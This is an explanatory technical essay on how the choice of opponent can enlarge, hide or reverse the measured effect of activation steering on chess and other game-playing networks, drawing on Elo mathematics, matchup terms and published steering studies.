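# Choice of opponent as a confound in closed-loop studies of edited game agents

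## Edited game agents, closed-loop tests and the four kinds of opponent

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many of its experiments use networks that play chess or other games, because the rules are exact and a strong engine can judge any move. Researchers often edit such a network by changing some of its internal numbers while it runs. They may want to change how much weight it gives to a concept such as king safety, or what it plans to play next. They can then let the edited network play whole games to see what the edit does, but the result depends partly on the opponent. An edit that makes a chess network more aggressive could win points against an opponent who defends badly and lose them against one who defends well. A report that an edit helped is therefore incomplete if it doesn't identify the opponent.

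### Policy networks, activations and steering

A policy network takes a description of a position and returns a probability for every legal move. The simplest player built on such a network always plays the most probable move. Another kind draws moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, which gives more varied games. The network computes the probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every position, whereas the weights, which define each layer's calculation, stay fixed after training.

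Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is a vector of the same length, and the number α sets the strength and direction of the edit. The later layers receive h′ in place of h and calculate as usual. The weights don't change, so setting α to zero restores the original network.

Finding v is the hard part. A common method subtracts the average activation over examples that do not show the wanted behaviour from the average over examples that do. This can fail in agents that act step by step. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes and tried to steer it towards the upper one. At the fork both routes start from the same observation, so the activations are identical and their difference is zero. With this method,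 the probability of the upper route was about 0.41, compared with 0.43 without steering. A vector computed from the gradients of a reward raised it to 0.82. Steering has a mixed record in language models too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects were unreliable or even counterproductive. Researchers therefore still have to measure what a vector does, whatever behaviour it is named after.

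The edited agent is the network with the change, and the unedited agent is the same network without it. A concept edit targets the weight the agent gives to some feature of the position or game, such as king safety or the skill of the player it imitates. A plan edit targets the agent's internal representation of its future moves.

### A concept edit in Leela Chess Zero

A useful running example is the concept edit that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) made to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Earlier researchers had found learned look-ahead in Leela's network, meaning internal traces of moves still to come. The network has 15 layers and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Leela normally combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but the steering experiments used the network alone and played its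 most probable move. In many puzzles, the intermediate layers ranked the winning move first but the final output favoured another, often a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a bias towards safe play, and they used steering to test this.

They first needed a number for how far the network's choices favour safety. They took it from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the Stockfish engine whose hand-written evaluation has separate terms for such things as king safety and threats. If a legal move m leads from position s to position s′, the change in a concept c is c(s′) − c(s). Weighting each change by the probability π(m) that the network gives to the move, and summing over all legal moves, gives the network's concept preference:

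Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

A high value for the term "opponent threats" means that the network favours moves that reduce the threats against it. The gradient of Δc, the direction of change in a layer's activations that raises Δc fastest, was computed for 10,000 positions from computer games. It was then averaged over all positions and squares and rescaled to the average length of an activation at that layer. The same vector, multiplied by α, is added to every square. At α = −0.5, the added vector points against the concept and is half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

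The test used 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single clearly winning line. A puzzle counted as solved if the network reproduced all of the player's moves in the recorded line or gave checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, to avoid choosing and judging a setting on the same puzzles. They repeated this over 200 random splits. The unsteered network solved 88.6%. Steering against "opponent threats" at layer 13, the second-to-last, raised the rate to 92.4%. At the best single strength, −0.5, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the unsteered network had failed and failed 129 that it had solved.

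Two checks suggest that the gain is unlikely to be luck. Fifty random vectors tested under the same protocol did much worse. The same setting also recovered the solution in 71.7% of a separate collection of 8,595 puzzles, where the solution had appeared in an intermediate layer and then vanished. The experiment is strong evidence that a bias towards safety suppresses winning moves in puzzles.

### Open-loop tests and closed-loop tests

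The puzzle experiment does not show whether the steered network would play better chess. It is an open-loop test, meaning that it uses fixed positions and the agent's move does not alter what the agent sees next. Each puzzle comes with the best replies already recorded. If the network finds the first move, the recorded reply follows. If it plays another move that does not lead to mate, the puzzle counts as failed, and no opponent has to find the refutation.

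The choice of positions also matters. Every puzzle contains a win, and Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles adversarial by construction because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a forcing sequence that goes against cautious habits. By their figures, the steered network solved about 45% of the roughly 1,140 puzzles that the original had failed, and failed about 1.5% of the roughly 8,860 that the original had solved. Most positions in an ordinary game contain no winning combination, so steering has fewer missed wins to correct there, and any harm from ignoring threats can affect many more moves. The net effect of steering in ordinary games could therefore be positive or negative.

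The paper does not settle the point, because all its games use unsteered versions of the network. They consist of a tournament between policies read from successive layers and a run on Lichess in which the bots met only other bots. The puzzle results do give one reason to expect a smaller effect from the full engine, since search already repairs much of what steering repairs. On the puzzles with vanished solutions, where the network alone plays none of the right first moves, the unsteered engine found 53.7% of those moves with a search limited to 8 nodes (roughly, positions examined) and 97.8% with 800. A report of an edited agent in play should therefore state whether the agent includes the search.

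Other chess edits have the same gap. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) steered Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They used fixed positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. In the lowest rating band, steering features tied to the relevant chess concepts raised best-move accuracy from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random steering reached 16.3%. Maia-2 also takes the opponent's rating as an input, which Jiao and colleagues always set equal to the player's own. In real games the experimenter would have to choose which opponent rating to give the network, and that choice could change the network's moves before the opponent had made any. Poupart and colleagues steered an older Maia network on puzzles and acknowledge that puzzle likelihood measures tactical preference, not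 playing strength.

A closed-loop test runs over whole games, so that each move and each reply shape the later positions. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, make the underlying point about robots: an activation edit affects the current action and also the future observations that the edited policy brings about. (The "closed-loop" of their title describes an edit that adjusts itself to the robot's situation. A fixed vector can go through a closed-loop test just as well.)

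*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies both kinds of test to a robot arm and shows how far their results can diverge. The experimenters told the arm to pick up one object and edited its activations so that it would reach for another. They compared two ways of splitting activations into editable features. On fixed scenes, the two methods reproduced 83.8% and 81.9% of the shift in planned movement that a full swap of activations produced. Over whole episodes, with 60 trials for each method, the arm put the substituted object in the basket in 93.3% of trials with one method and 75.0% with the other. The comparison is rough because a planned movement and a finished task are different measures, but nobody could have predicted the 18-point gap over whole episodes from the two-point gap on fixed scenes. The arm also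 had no opponent, whereas a chess agent faces one that chooses its replies in order to win.

### Score and Elo difference

Closed-loop tests usually measure the agent's score, which is its average number of points per game, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The effect of an edit against an opponent is the edited agent's score against that opponent minus the unedited agent's.

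Chess players often convert scores into Elo differences. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the Elo formula predicts the score

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 100, the power of ten is about 0.56 and E is about 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. Solving for d gives d = 400 · log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). As an invented example, suppose the unedited agent scores 0.50 against some engine and the edited agent scores 0.56. The effect is 0.06 in score, or about 42 Elo points, against that engine. Treating this as a gain in general strength assumes that the edited agent would gain the same 42 points against every other opponent, and a study with a single opponent cannot check this.

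### The four kinds of opponent

A fixed-strength engine is a game program that the researcher keeps at one version and setting throughout the study, such as Stockfish at a given skill level. Its characteristic pattern of mistakes also stays the same. Individual replies can still vary, because weakened engines often choose among moves partly at random. The engine's strength can also drift if it has a time limit per move and the computer slows down.

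An unedited copy is the original network playing against the edited version. Its weights and its method of choosing moves stay constant, so only the positions it faces can change. It also shares any blind spots that training gave both networks. Leela's input includes the seven preceding positions, so it can reply differently to the same board when a different sequence of moves led there.

An adaptive learner changes its play in response to earlier games against the agent. Its learning rule stays constant, and so does its starting point if the researcher resets it. Its play in the hundredth game can differ from its play in the first, and how it differs depends on what the agent did in between. Researchers therefore need to report the game number with any result against a learner.

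Human players are the least constant kind of opponent. A researcher can fix who takes part, their starting ratings, the time control and what they know about the agent, but people still get tired and curious, and they try things out. They also learn from game to game, so a long series against the same people resembles a series against a learner, except that the researcher can't reset them.

No published study appears to have tested one edit against all four kinds of opponent. Poupart and colleagues come nearest, in simulated football. They took a team policy that pressed hard and seldom passed, and fitted three steering vectors to increase passing, each from matches against a different opponent. They then tested each vector, without refitting, against those three opponents and the team's own original policy. Mean completed passes rose against all of them, although results varied widely from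 match to match. This is good evidence that a change in behaviour can persist when the opponent changes, at least among opponents that do not learn, but it does not show whether the edits affect winning. In their main comparison, where the team played itself, steering raised completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 a match. Mean goal difference went from 0.2 to −0.4, but it varied too much to tell that change from chance.

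### Effect modifier, confounder and mediating reply

People who say the opponent "confounds" a study may mean any of three things, each with a different remedy. The edited agent's games are one arm of the study, and the unedited agent's games are the other.

If the edited and unedited agents face the same opponent, the comparison is fair for that opponent, but the size or sign of the effect may change with a different one. The opponent is then an effect modifier. For example, a Leela network steered away from caution might outscore the unedited network against an engine that mishandles sacrifices but score lower than it against an engine that defends well. Both results would be valid, so the researcher has to name the opponent along with the effect. Testing against more opponents shows more of how the effect varies.

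An opponent is a confounder when it differs between the arms for reasons unrelated to the edit. If the edited network plays Stockfish at skill level 5 while the unedited network's results come from older games at level 8, the edited network will probably score higher even if the edit does nothing. The same bias can arise by accident if the engine is updated halfway through the study, or if a server happens to match the two arms with different people. Playing more games makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Giving both arms the same opponents under the same conditions does.

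The opponent's replies have a third role as a mediator, an intermediate step through which the edit affects the result. The steered network gives up a knight to open the enemy king's position, the opponent takes the knight, and the game then depends on whether the king gets away. Forcing the same replies in both arms would remove this path and turn the study back into a puzzle test. The opponent's way of choosing replies must match between the arms at the start of play, but the replies themselves must be free to differ. Likewise, comparing only games in which the opponent replied alike in both arms discards part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

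## How an opponent can enlarge, hide or reverse a measured effect

An edit changes some of the agent's moves, but the value of those moves depends on how the opponent replies. The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning, gives an exact formula for this dependence, which shows how an effect can grow, shrink or change sign when only the opponent changes.

### The effect as a sum over positions

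With u(a, o) for the average score of agent a against opponent o, the effect of an edit is

Δ(o) = u(edited, o) − u(unedited, o)

Now take any position s with the agent to move. Let V(s) be the average score that the unedited agent would make by playing on from s against o. Let Q(s, m) be the average score if the agent first plays the move m and the unedited agent then plays the rest of the game against o. The difference Q(s, m) − V(s) is how much better or worse m is than the unedited agent's usual play in that position. According to the lemma,

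Δ(o) = average of Σ [Q(s, m) − V(s)]

The sum is over every position s in which the edited agent moves during one game, and m is the move it plays in s. The average is over the edited agent's games against o.

In the proof, neighbouring terms of the sum cancel. After the agent plays m and the opponent replies, the game reaches a new position s′, and Q(s, m) is the average of V(s′) over the possible replies. Each Q therefore cancels, on average, the V of the next position. This leaves only the final result of the game, which averages u(edited, o), and the V of the first position, which averages u(unedited, o).

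In this formula, the opponent's replies help determine which positions occur and also determine what a move is worth in each one, because V and Q both describe games against o. Suppose an edit changes the agent's play only in positions where it can sacrifice a knight for an attack on the king, and that this chance arises at most once per game.

| Opponent | Games in which the chance arises | Average gain from the sacrifice | Effect on score |
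|---|---|---|---|
| A: castles late, defends badly | 30% | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| B: castles early, defends badly | 5% | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| C: castles late, defends well | 30% | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The edit is the same in all three rows. The effect almost vanishes against B because the position rarely arises, and it changes sign against C because the sacrifice fails. In the Leela puzzle test, by contrast, the chosen puzzles and recorded replies fixed the positions and the value of each move in advance.

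Researchers can estimate the terms of the sum directly. They can take a position from one of the edited agent's games and have the unedited agent play it out many times against o, starting either with the edited agent's move or with its own choice. The difference between the two average scores estimates Q(s, m) − V(s). They can repeat this from the same positions with a second opponent. If Q(s, m) − V(s) is the same for each move against both opponents but the overall effects differ, the gap must come from the positions reached.

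The lemma holds only if o always chooses its replies by the same rule and s includes everything that rule depends on. If o is an adaptive learner, s must therefore include all the earlier games.

### Floors, ceilings and draws

Even an edit that costs the same playing strength against everyone produces different drops in score, because scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. Take an invented edit that costs the agent exactly 100 Elo points against every opponent. The Elo formula gives these results:

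| Opponent | Score before | Score after | Points lost per 100 games | Fall relative to old score | Rise in points conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Elo weaker | 90.9% | 84.9% | 6.0 | 7% | 66% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 36.0% | 14.0 | 28% | 28% |
| 400 Elo stronger | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.8 | 41% | 4% |

The measured drop would be nearly four times as large against an equal opponent as against the much stronger one, because the slope of the Elo curve varies with the expected score. At an expected score E, one Elo point changes the score by (ln 10/400) · E(1 − E). This change is largest when the players are equal (E = 0.5) and falls to about a third of that at a gap of 400 points. A small study with a badly mismatched opponent can easily miss the effect.

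The three cases rank differently when the change is expressed as a ratio. The edited agent loses the fewest points against the strong opponent, but its score there falls by 41%, the largest relative drop. The relative rise in points conceded is largest against the weak opponent, at 66%. All these figures describe the same loss of strength, so a reader needs both raw scores to compare studies.

Converting the scores back to Elo recovers the 100 points in every row, but only because the example uses the Elo formula to generate the scores. With real results, a small change in a score near 0% or 100% can change the converted rating a lot. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) compared 19 chess models, most of which played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. The strongest was Matilda, which combines a network that imitates human play with engine search. Its rating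 was 3009, which corresponds to a score of about 99.7%, or about three points dropped in 1,000 games. If it had dropped five points, its rating would have been about 2920. A fit that also included Matilda's games against three other models gave it a rating of 2674.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, encountered the floor effect in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots of them. On the largest board, about 2,000 Elo points separated random play from perfect play. By the Elo formula, a random player should win about one game in 100,000 against a perfect one (Jones writes one in a million), so a match of practical length can hardly measure the weakest agents.

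Jones rated the agents in two ways, which helps show how much the opponent matters. The agents played one another in a large league, and each also played about 64,000 games against a single top-rated agent. The estimated gain from ten times as much training compute was 510 Elo points in the league and 600 against the single opponent. The two patterns are similar, as Jones concluded, but the second method gives an estimate about 18% larger.

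Draws can also hide an effect in the middle of the scale, where the Elo curve is steepest. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes this in international correspondence chess, where players may take weeks over a move and the best ones rely on engines. Both sides play so close to perfectly that even the strongest players rarely gain a decisive advantage, and the ratings no longer separate them well. The same could happen when an edited agent with a deep search meets a strong engine. Suppose the unedited agent wins 2.5% of its games, loses 2.5% and draws the rest, and an edit doubles its losses by turning draws into losses. Its score falls only from 50% to 48.75%, so researchers should report wins, draws and losses separately.

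### The matchup term

Floors, ceilings and draws can shrink a loss almost to nothing, but they can't turn it into a gain. For that, the edit must change something that a single rating leaves out. Let r_i and r_j be the ratings of two players. Their expected result, expressed as an Elo difference, is then

d_ij = r_i − r_j + c_ij

Here c_ij is the matchup term, the part of the result that the two ratings do not explain. Swapping the players reverses its sign, so c_ji = −c_ij.

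Suppose an edit lowers an agent's rating by 30 points, but raises its matchup term by 80 against opponent A and lowers it by 20 against opponent B. If the unedited agent was level with both, the edited agent is 50 points ahead of A and 50 behind B. Its expected score rises from 50% to 57% against A and falls to 43% against B. Two careful studies, one using A and the other using B, would lead to opposite conclusions about the edit.

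The split between rating and matchup term depends on the pool of opponents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that an Elo rating is essentially an average over the opponents in the pool, and that adding copies of an opponent that an agent beats inflates the agent's rating. The edit would seem to add 40 points on average in a pool with nine copies of the first opponent above and one of the second, and to subtract 40 if the proportions were swapped.

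Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a way to model the matchup term. In its simplest form, each player has two extra numbers, a and b, besides the rating, and

c_ij = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

An edit that changes the agent's two numbers by δa and δb changes its matchup term against opponent j by δa · b_j − δb · a_j. Against an opponent with numbers −a_j and −b_j, the change has the same size but the opposite sign. In this model, an edit that shifts an agent's style therefore helps against some possible opponents and hurts against others.

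The model was fitted to results from eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version. Against Zen, a rival program, the policy version won every game and the value version won only 40%. Ordinary Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings, while the model, which uses two extra numbers, predicted all three correctly.

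Suppose a researcher had produced the value version by editing the policy version. A test against the unedited copy would show a gain of 20 percentage points over an even score, but a test against Zen would show a loss of 60 points. The example shows that a reversal can happen in practice. It can't be used to estimate how often edits cause one, because the two versions differ by much more than a typical activation edit.

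### The size of matchup terms in real games

For chess, Badanin's comparison gives the most direct numbers. Besides the ratings from games against Stockfish alone, Badanin fitted one rating per player to all 64,746 games among the 19 models and Stockfish, holding Stockfish at 2000. If one rating per player fully explained the results, the two sets of ratings would differ only by chance. Subtracting the fitted rating from the Stockfish-only rating therefore estimates each model's matchup term against Stockfish. The estimates range from −157 Elo points for Maia-2, the network trained to imitate human players, to +335 for Matilda, whose figure is unreliable because of the ceiling. The median absolute value is 91 points.

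Badanin suggests this happens because the limited Stockfish mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, so the rating measures how well a model copes with that particular mixture. The individual estimates are rough, however, because the public models never played each other and can be compared only through their games against Stockfish and three closely related versions of Badanin's own network, CHSM8. Any quirk that the three versions share will affect every fitted rating.

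The raw scores avoid this problem and show a clear reversal. Maia-2 and chess-gpt2-uci, a language model trained on written game records, both played the limited Stockfish and the base version of CHSM8. The scores against Stockfish follow from the published ratings.

| | Against limited Stockfish | Against base CHSM8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 12% | 36% |
| chess-gpt2-uci | 22% | 15% |
| Difference | −10 points | +21 points |

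The matches against CHSM8 had 200 games each, and the gap there is far too large to be due to chance. A researcher would rank chess-gpt2-uci first using only Stockfish as the opponent, but Maia-2 first using only CHSM8. As with the Go programs, these are two separate networks rather than edited and unedited versions of the same one.

Ratings from Stockfish also failed to predict matches between other models. A version of CHSM8 with further training rated 1890, below two public models at 2001 and 2021. The Elo formula gives it expected scores of 35% and 32% against them, but it won both matches, scoring 57.5% and 56.1%.

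Large matchup terms can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A game or group of players without cycles is called transitive. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied where on the strength scale cycles occur. For most of their games, they built about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. Across all the pairings, cycles were most common among agents of middling strength and rarer towards the top and bottom, a pattern they compare to the shape of a spinning top. They suggest this is because few styles can counter very strong players, and very weak players lose to almost everybody.

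Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same shape in human chess, using a collection of more than one billion games from two online servers. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, calculated the average result between each pair of bands and counted the cycles of three bands. The count peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the method to over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found the most cycles at middle ratings.

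These two studies are weaker evidence for matchup terms than they first appear. A rating band mixes players of many styles, so a cycle between bands does not measure how much any one player's style matters. The count treats any average result above zero as a win, however narrow, so chance alone can create cycles between neighbouring bands. Where two bands had no games against each other, the researchers used the Elo prediction, which contains no cycles. This would tend to reduce the number of cycles at the extremes, where games are scarce.

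Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program that learned by playing itself. The winning probabilities were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.63, from at least 100 games per pairing. (The text names the wrong winner for the third pairing, since the results form a cycle only if the other version won.) With 100 games, 0.54 is within one standard error of an even match, so the cycle may not be real. The other two results are more convincing, and they make a single ordering of the three versions doubtful even without the 0.54 result.

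If the spinning-top model also applies to neural networks, matchup terms should be larger for an edited mid-strength policy network than for an edited strong engine with search. An edit that badly weakens a strong network could also move it into the middle region. Nobody has tested either prediction on edited agents.

### The objection that chess is nearly transitive

A sceptic could argue that one well-chosen opponent is enough in chess, because the better player usually wins whatever the styles involved. Several studies support the premise. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive by their method. They found professional StarCraft II less transitive, even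 among pairs who had met more than 200 times. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) had language models compete at five board games and found many cycles in every game except chess.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested whether one fixed rating per player can account for the results in eight datasets, including online chess with 185,000 players. Tang and colleagues fitted ratings to one part of the games and checked whether these improved predictions of the remaining games beyond what freshly fitted ratings could do. If one fixed rating per player were enough, the earlier ratings should add nothing, but they helped in all eight datasets. With so much data, however, even a tiny misfit is detectable, and it need not come from matchups. Giving each chess player extra numbers for style reduced the average prediction error only from 0.6391 to 0.6387.

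They explain this partly by sparse data, since most players meet only a small fraction of the others, which leaves too little information to estimate matchup terms. A steering study, by contrast, has a handful of agents and perhaps thousands of games per pairing. In simulations with that much data, models with extra numbers predicted better than Elo whenever the single-rating model was wrong. In the two real datasets of this kind, the extra numbers helped for the card game Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and over 4,600 games for each, but not for comparisons between language models.

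The objection also confuses transitivity with a stronger condition. A set of players is transitive if no players in it form a cycle. The Elo formula also requires the Elo differences to add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Bertrand and colleagues show that a transitive trio can violate the second condition badly enough for Elo to rank the players in the wrong order.

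Their example can be adapted to an edited agent, here with invented numbers. The edited agent scores 55% against the unedited agent and 55% against a weak engine. The unedited agent scores 95% against the same engine. There is no cycle, since the edited agent beats both others and the unedited agent beats the engine. Yet the measured effect of the edit is +5 points against the unedited agent, relative to an even score, and −40 points against the engine. Elo ratings from these three matches would also place the unedited agent above the edited one, although it loses their direct match.

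Bertrand and colleagues give each player a strength s and a consistency v. The Elo difference between two players becomes v_i · v_j · (s_i − s_j), so a less consistent player gets results closer to 50% against everyone. An edit towards wild, risky play might halve an agent's consistency and leave its strength unchanged. Its expected score would then fall from 90.9% to 76.0% against an opponent that was 400 Elo points weaker before the edit, rise from 9.1% to 24.0% against one that was 400 points stronger, and stay at 50% against one of equal strength. The effect reverses with the opponent's strength even though the game remains transitive.

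The Lichess finding covers only strong players who met often, and the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles at that level. The method also classifies a set of results by its largest component, so a set it labels "transitive" may still contain smaller cyclic components.

An edit can produce play that does not fit the patterns seen among existing players. Human players adjust their style over years to win, and they drop habits that opponents punish. An edited agent has had no such correction. A researcher may have pushed it towards sacrifices because it would not otherwise play them, and its later moves still come from a network that learned to play in another style.

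Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a game's rules set almost no limit on how much results can depend on the opponent. If players can make enough free choices before the result is beyond their control, then for any table of wins and losses there is a set of strategies that produces it. In the proof, each strategy uses its first moves to signal its identity, and the two players then steer the game to the result in the table. For Go, the table can have at least 2^1000 rows. The theorem shows that the rules alone can't guarantee small matchup terms, but it doesn't show that large ones are likely, because no real agent plays like this.

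The size of these effects for a style edit has to be measured, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Badanin trained the base version of CHSM8 further on 26 million games between strong players. Its rating rose by 53 points both against Stockfish (from 1837 to 1890) and in the fit over all opponents (from 1953 to 2006), so testing against Stockfish alone gave the correct gain. Such training aims to improve play in general, much as the skill vector for Chess-GPT does, and may change the matchup term very little.

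Badanin then trained separate versions to imitate individual grandmasters, which is closer to a change of style. The Magnus Carlsen version gained 13 points against Stockfish and 16 in the overall fit, so its matchup term barely changed. It also played much as before, choosing Carlsen's actual move in 56.9% of positions, up from 55.4%. The Hikaru Nakamura version changed more, matching Nakamura's moves in 57.2% of positions, up from 54.0%, and it lost 40 points against Stockfish. Badanin concludes that fitting a style more closely reduces strength against an engine. But the Nakamura version played only Stockfish, so it is unclear whether it became weaker in general or only against Stockfish. Testing it in the same matches as the Carlsen version would answer this.

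## Testing against an engine of fixed strength

Researchers who test chess-playing language models in whole games usually choose a weakened Stockfish as the opponent. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta et al., 2026) reviewed 13 papers on such models. Only five estimated playing strength, and no two used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. An engine can play thousands of games under constant conditions, which is enough to detect a small effect. But each way of weakening an engine produces its own kind of mistake, and an edited agent can score more points by exploiting those mistakes without playing better in general.

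### The skill vector in Chess-GPT

The closest published case is Karvonen (2024), *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, which trained two small language models, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules or the position of the pieces. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

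A model can predict human games better if it can estimate the players' strength. Karvonen looked for such an estimate by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen made the skill vector by averaging the activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 high-skill games and subtracting the same average for 2,000 low-skill games. Adding the vector should push the model towards the moves of stronger players, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Adding 0.1 times the vector at layers 11 to 15 improved the 16-layer model most. The edit applied throughout each game, although the vector came only from mid-game activations.

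In each condition, the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at skill level 0, the lowest. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The Elo figures in this table come from applying the usual formula to each change in score.

| Model and start | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% (+23 Elo) | 11.9% (−492 Elo) |
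| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% (+36 Elo) | 5.5% (−491 Elo) |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% (+232 Elo) | 5.9% (−202 Elo) |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% (+155 Elo) | 3.6% (−279 Elo) |

The paper's abstract highlights a win rate improved "by up to 2.6 times", which is 43.2 divided by 16.7. That ratio depends heavily on the low starting score. The same gain of 232 Elo points would multiply a score of 2% by 3.6 but a score of 69.6% by only 1.3, to about 90%.

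From the normal start, the 16-layer model gained 2.7 points, about three standard errors. Karvonen suggests the model had little room to improve because the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the model's level. The vector could make the model imitate better players only within the limits of the model's ability.

The match rules can affect the score more than the edit does. The same unedited 16-layer model scored 64% against level 0 in an earlier test that limited Stockfish by time, compared with 69.6% under a node limit. That difference is about twice the measured effect of the vector. Using the earlier score as the baseline would have raised the apparent gain from 2.7 points to 8.3.

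Frisoni and colleagues later used this model as the starting point for versions that imitate grandmasters. In their matches, it scored only 54.1% against level 0, even though they also limited Stockfish to 100,000 nodes per move. They counted any illegal move as an immediate loss, which probably explains much of the gap. When they prevented illegal moves, five of the grandmaster versions scored 11 to 15 points higher.

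An edit that slightly increases a model's rate of illegal moves could score very badly under such a rule. Karvonen accepted skill edits that left over 98% of moves legal. If illegal moves occur independently, a model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time completes 40 moves without an illegal one in 92% of games, compared with 45% for a model at 98%.

### An erratic opponent and the model's estimate of skill

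Karvonen offers an explanation for the large gain after random moves. A model trained to predict human games should predict that weak moves follow weak moves, so after a random opening it may play like a poor player even though it can play better. The skill vector would partly reverse this effect. In Karvonen's test, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill play.

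The scores fit this explanation. Twenty random moves can give either side a large advantage by luck, but luck alone would pull a score of 69.6% towards 50%, not down to 16.7%. The probe result is weaker support than the figure suggests, because Karvonen trained the probe on human games and it could only label a game as high or low skill, even if the game was unlike anything in its training.

An opponent that blunders often might have a milder version of the same effect, though this is an inference from Karvonen's result and no published experiment appears to have tested it. The model reads both players' moves, and Lichess tends to pair players of similar rating, so a blunder by one player is some evidence that the other is weak too. Against an erratic engine, the unedited model's estimate of its own side's skill may fall during the game, which would leave more for the vector to restore. The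 same vector might then help less against an equally strong opponent that plays more steadily.

The inference could fail if the model keeps separate estimates for White and Black. Researchers could check this by recording the probe's output throughout games against both kinds of opponent. The possible bias is specific to agents that take the game's earlier moves as input, since a network given only the current position could not use a blunder from ten moves earlier to lower its estimate.

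### How Stockfish's skill levels weaken its play

Stockfish has skill levels from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, part of the engine's documentation, it considers several moves at the lower levels and sometimes plays a weaker one, with a probability that depends on the level. The source code gives the full procedure. In a 2025 copy of Stockfish, a weakened engine chooses its move in four steps:

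1. It searches one move deep, then two, and so on, counting each side's moves separately. At every depth it scores at least four candidate moves, if there are that many legal moves.
2. On completing a depth of 1 plus the skill level, it stops to choose. Level 0 chooses at depth 1 and level 5 at depth 6.
3. It adjusts the candidates' scores with a formula that includes a random term and picks the candidate with the highest result.
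4. It goes on searching until it reaches its time or node limit, but still plays the move it picked in step 3.

The formula for a candidate with score s is

adjusted score = s + [w · (t − s) + δ · r] / 128

Here w = 120 − 2 × level, and t is the score of the best candidate. The number δ is the gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn. For each candidate, the engine draws a new random whole number r from 0 to w − 1.

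At level 0, w is 120, so the term w · (t − s)/128 cancels 120/128 of a candidate's disadvantage and leaves a sixteenth. Suppose one candidate is sound and the other three are each three pawns worse. Their remaining handicap is less than a fifth of a pawn, while the random term can add up to 0.93 of a pawn, so level 0 plays the sound move only about 45% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for other levels, assuming the engine has scored the moves correctly. The last column is the largest disadvantage the random term can overcome.

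| Skill level | Depth at which it chooses | Chance of playing the only sound move | Worst possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45% | 14.9 pawns below the best |
| 5 | 6 | 73% | 6.1 pawns below the best |
| 10 | 11 | 97% | 3.5 pawns below the best |
| 15 | 16 | 100% | 2.3 pawns below the best |

These errors are most serious in sharp positions. If the other three candidates are only a tenth of a pawn worse than the best move, level 0 plays one of them about 68% of the time but loses almost nothing. If they are three pawns worse, it still plays one 55% of the time and loses three pawns when it does. The engine will therefore make more serious blunders if an edit leads to more positions with a single good reply.

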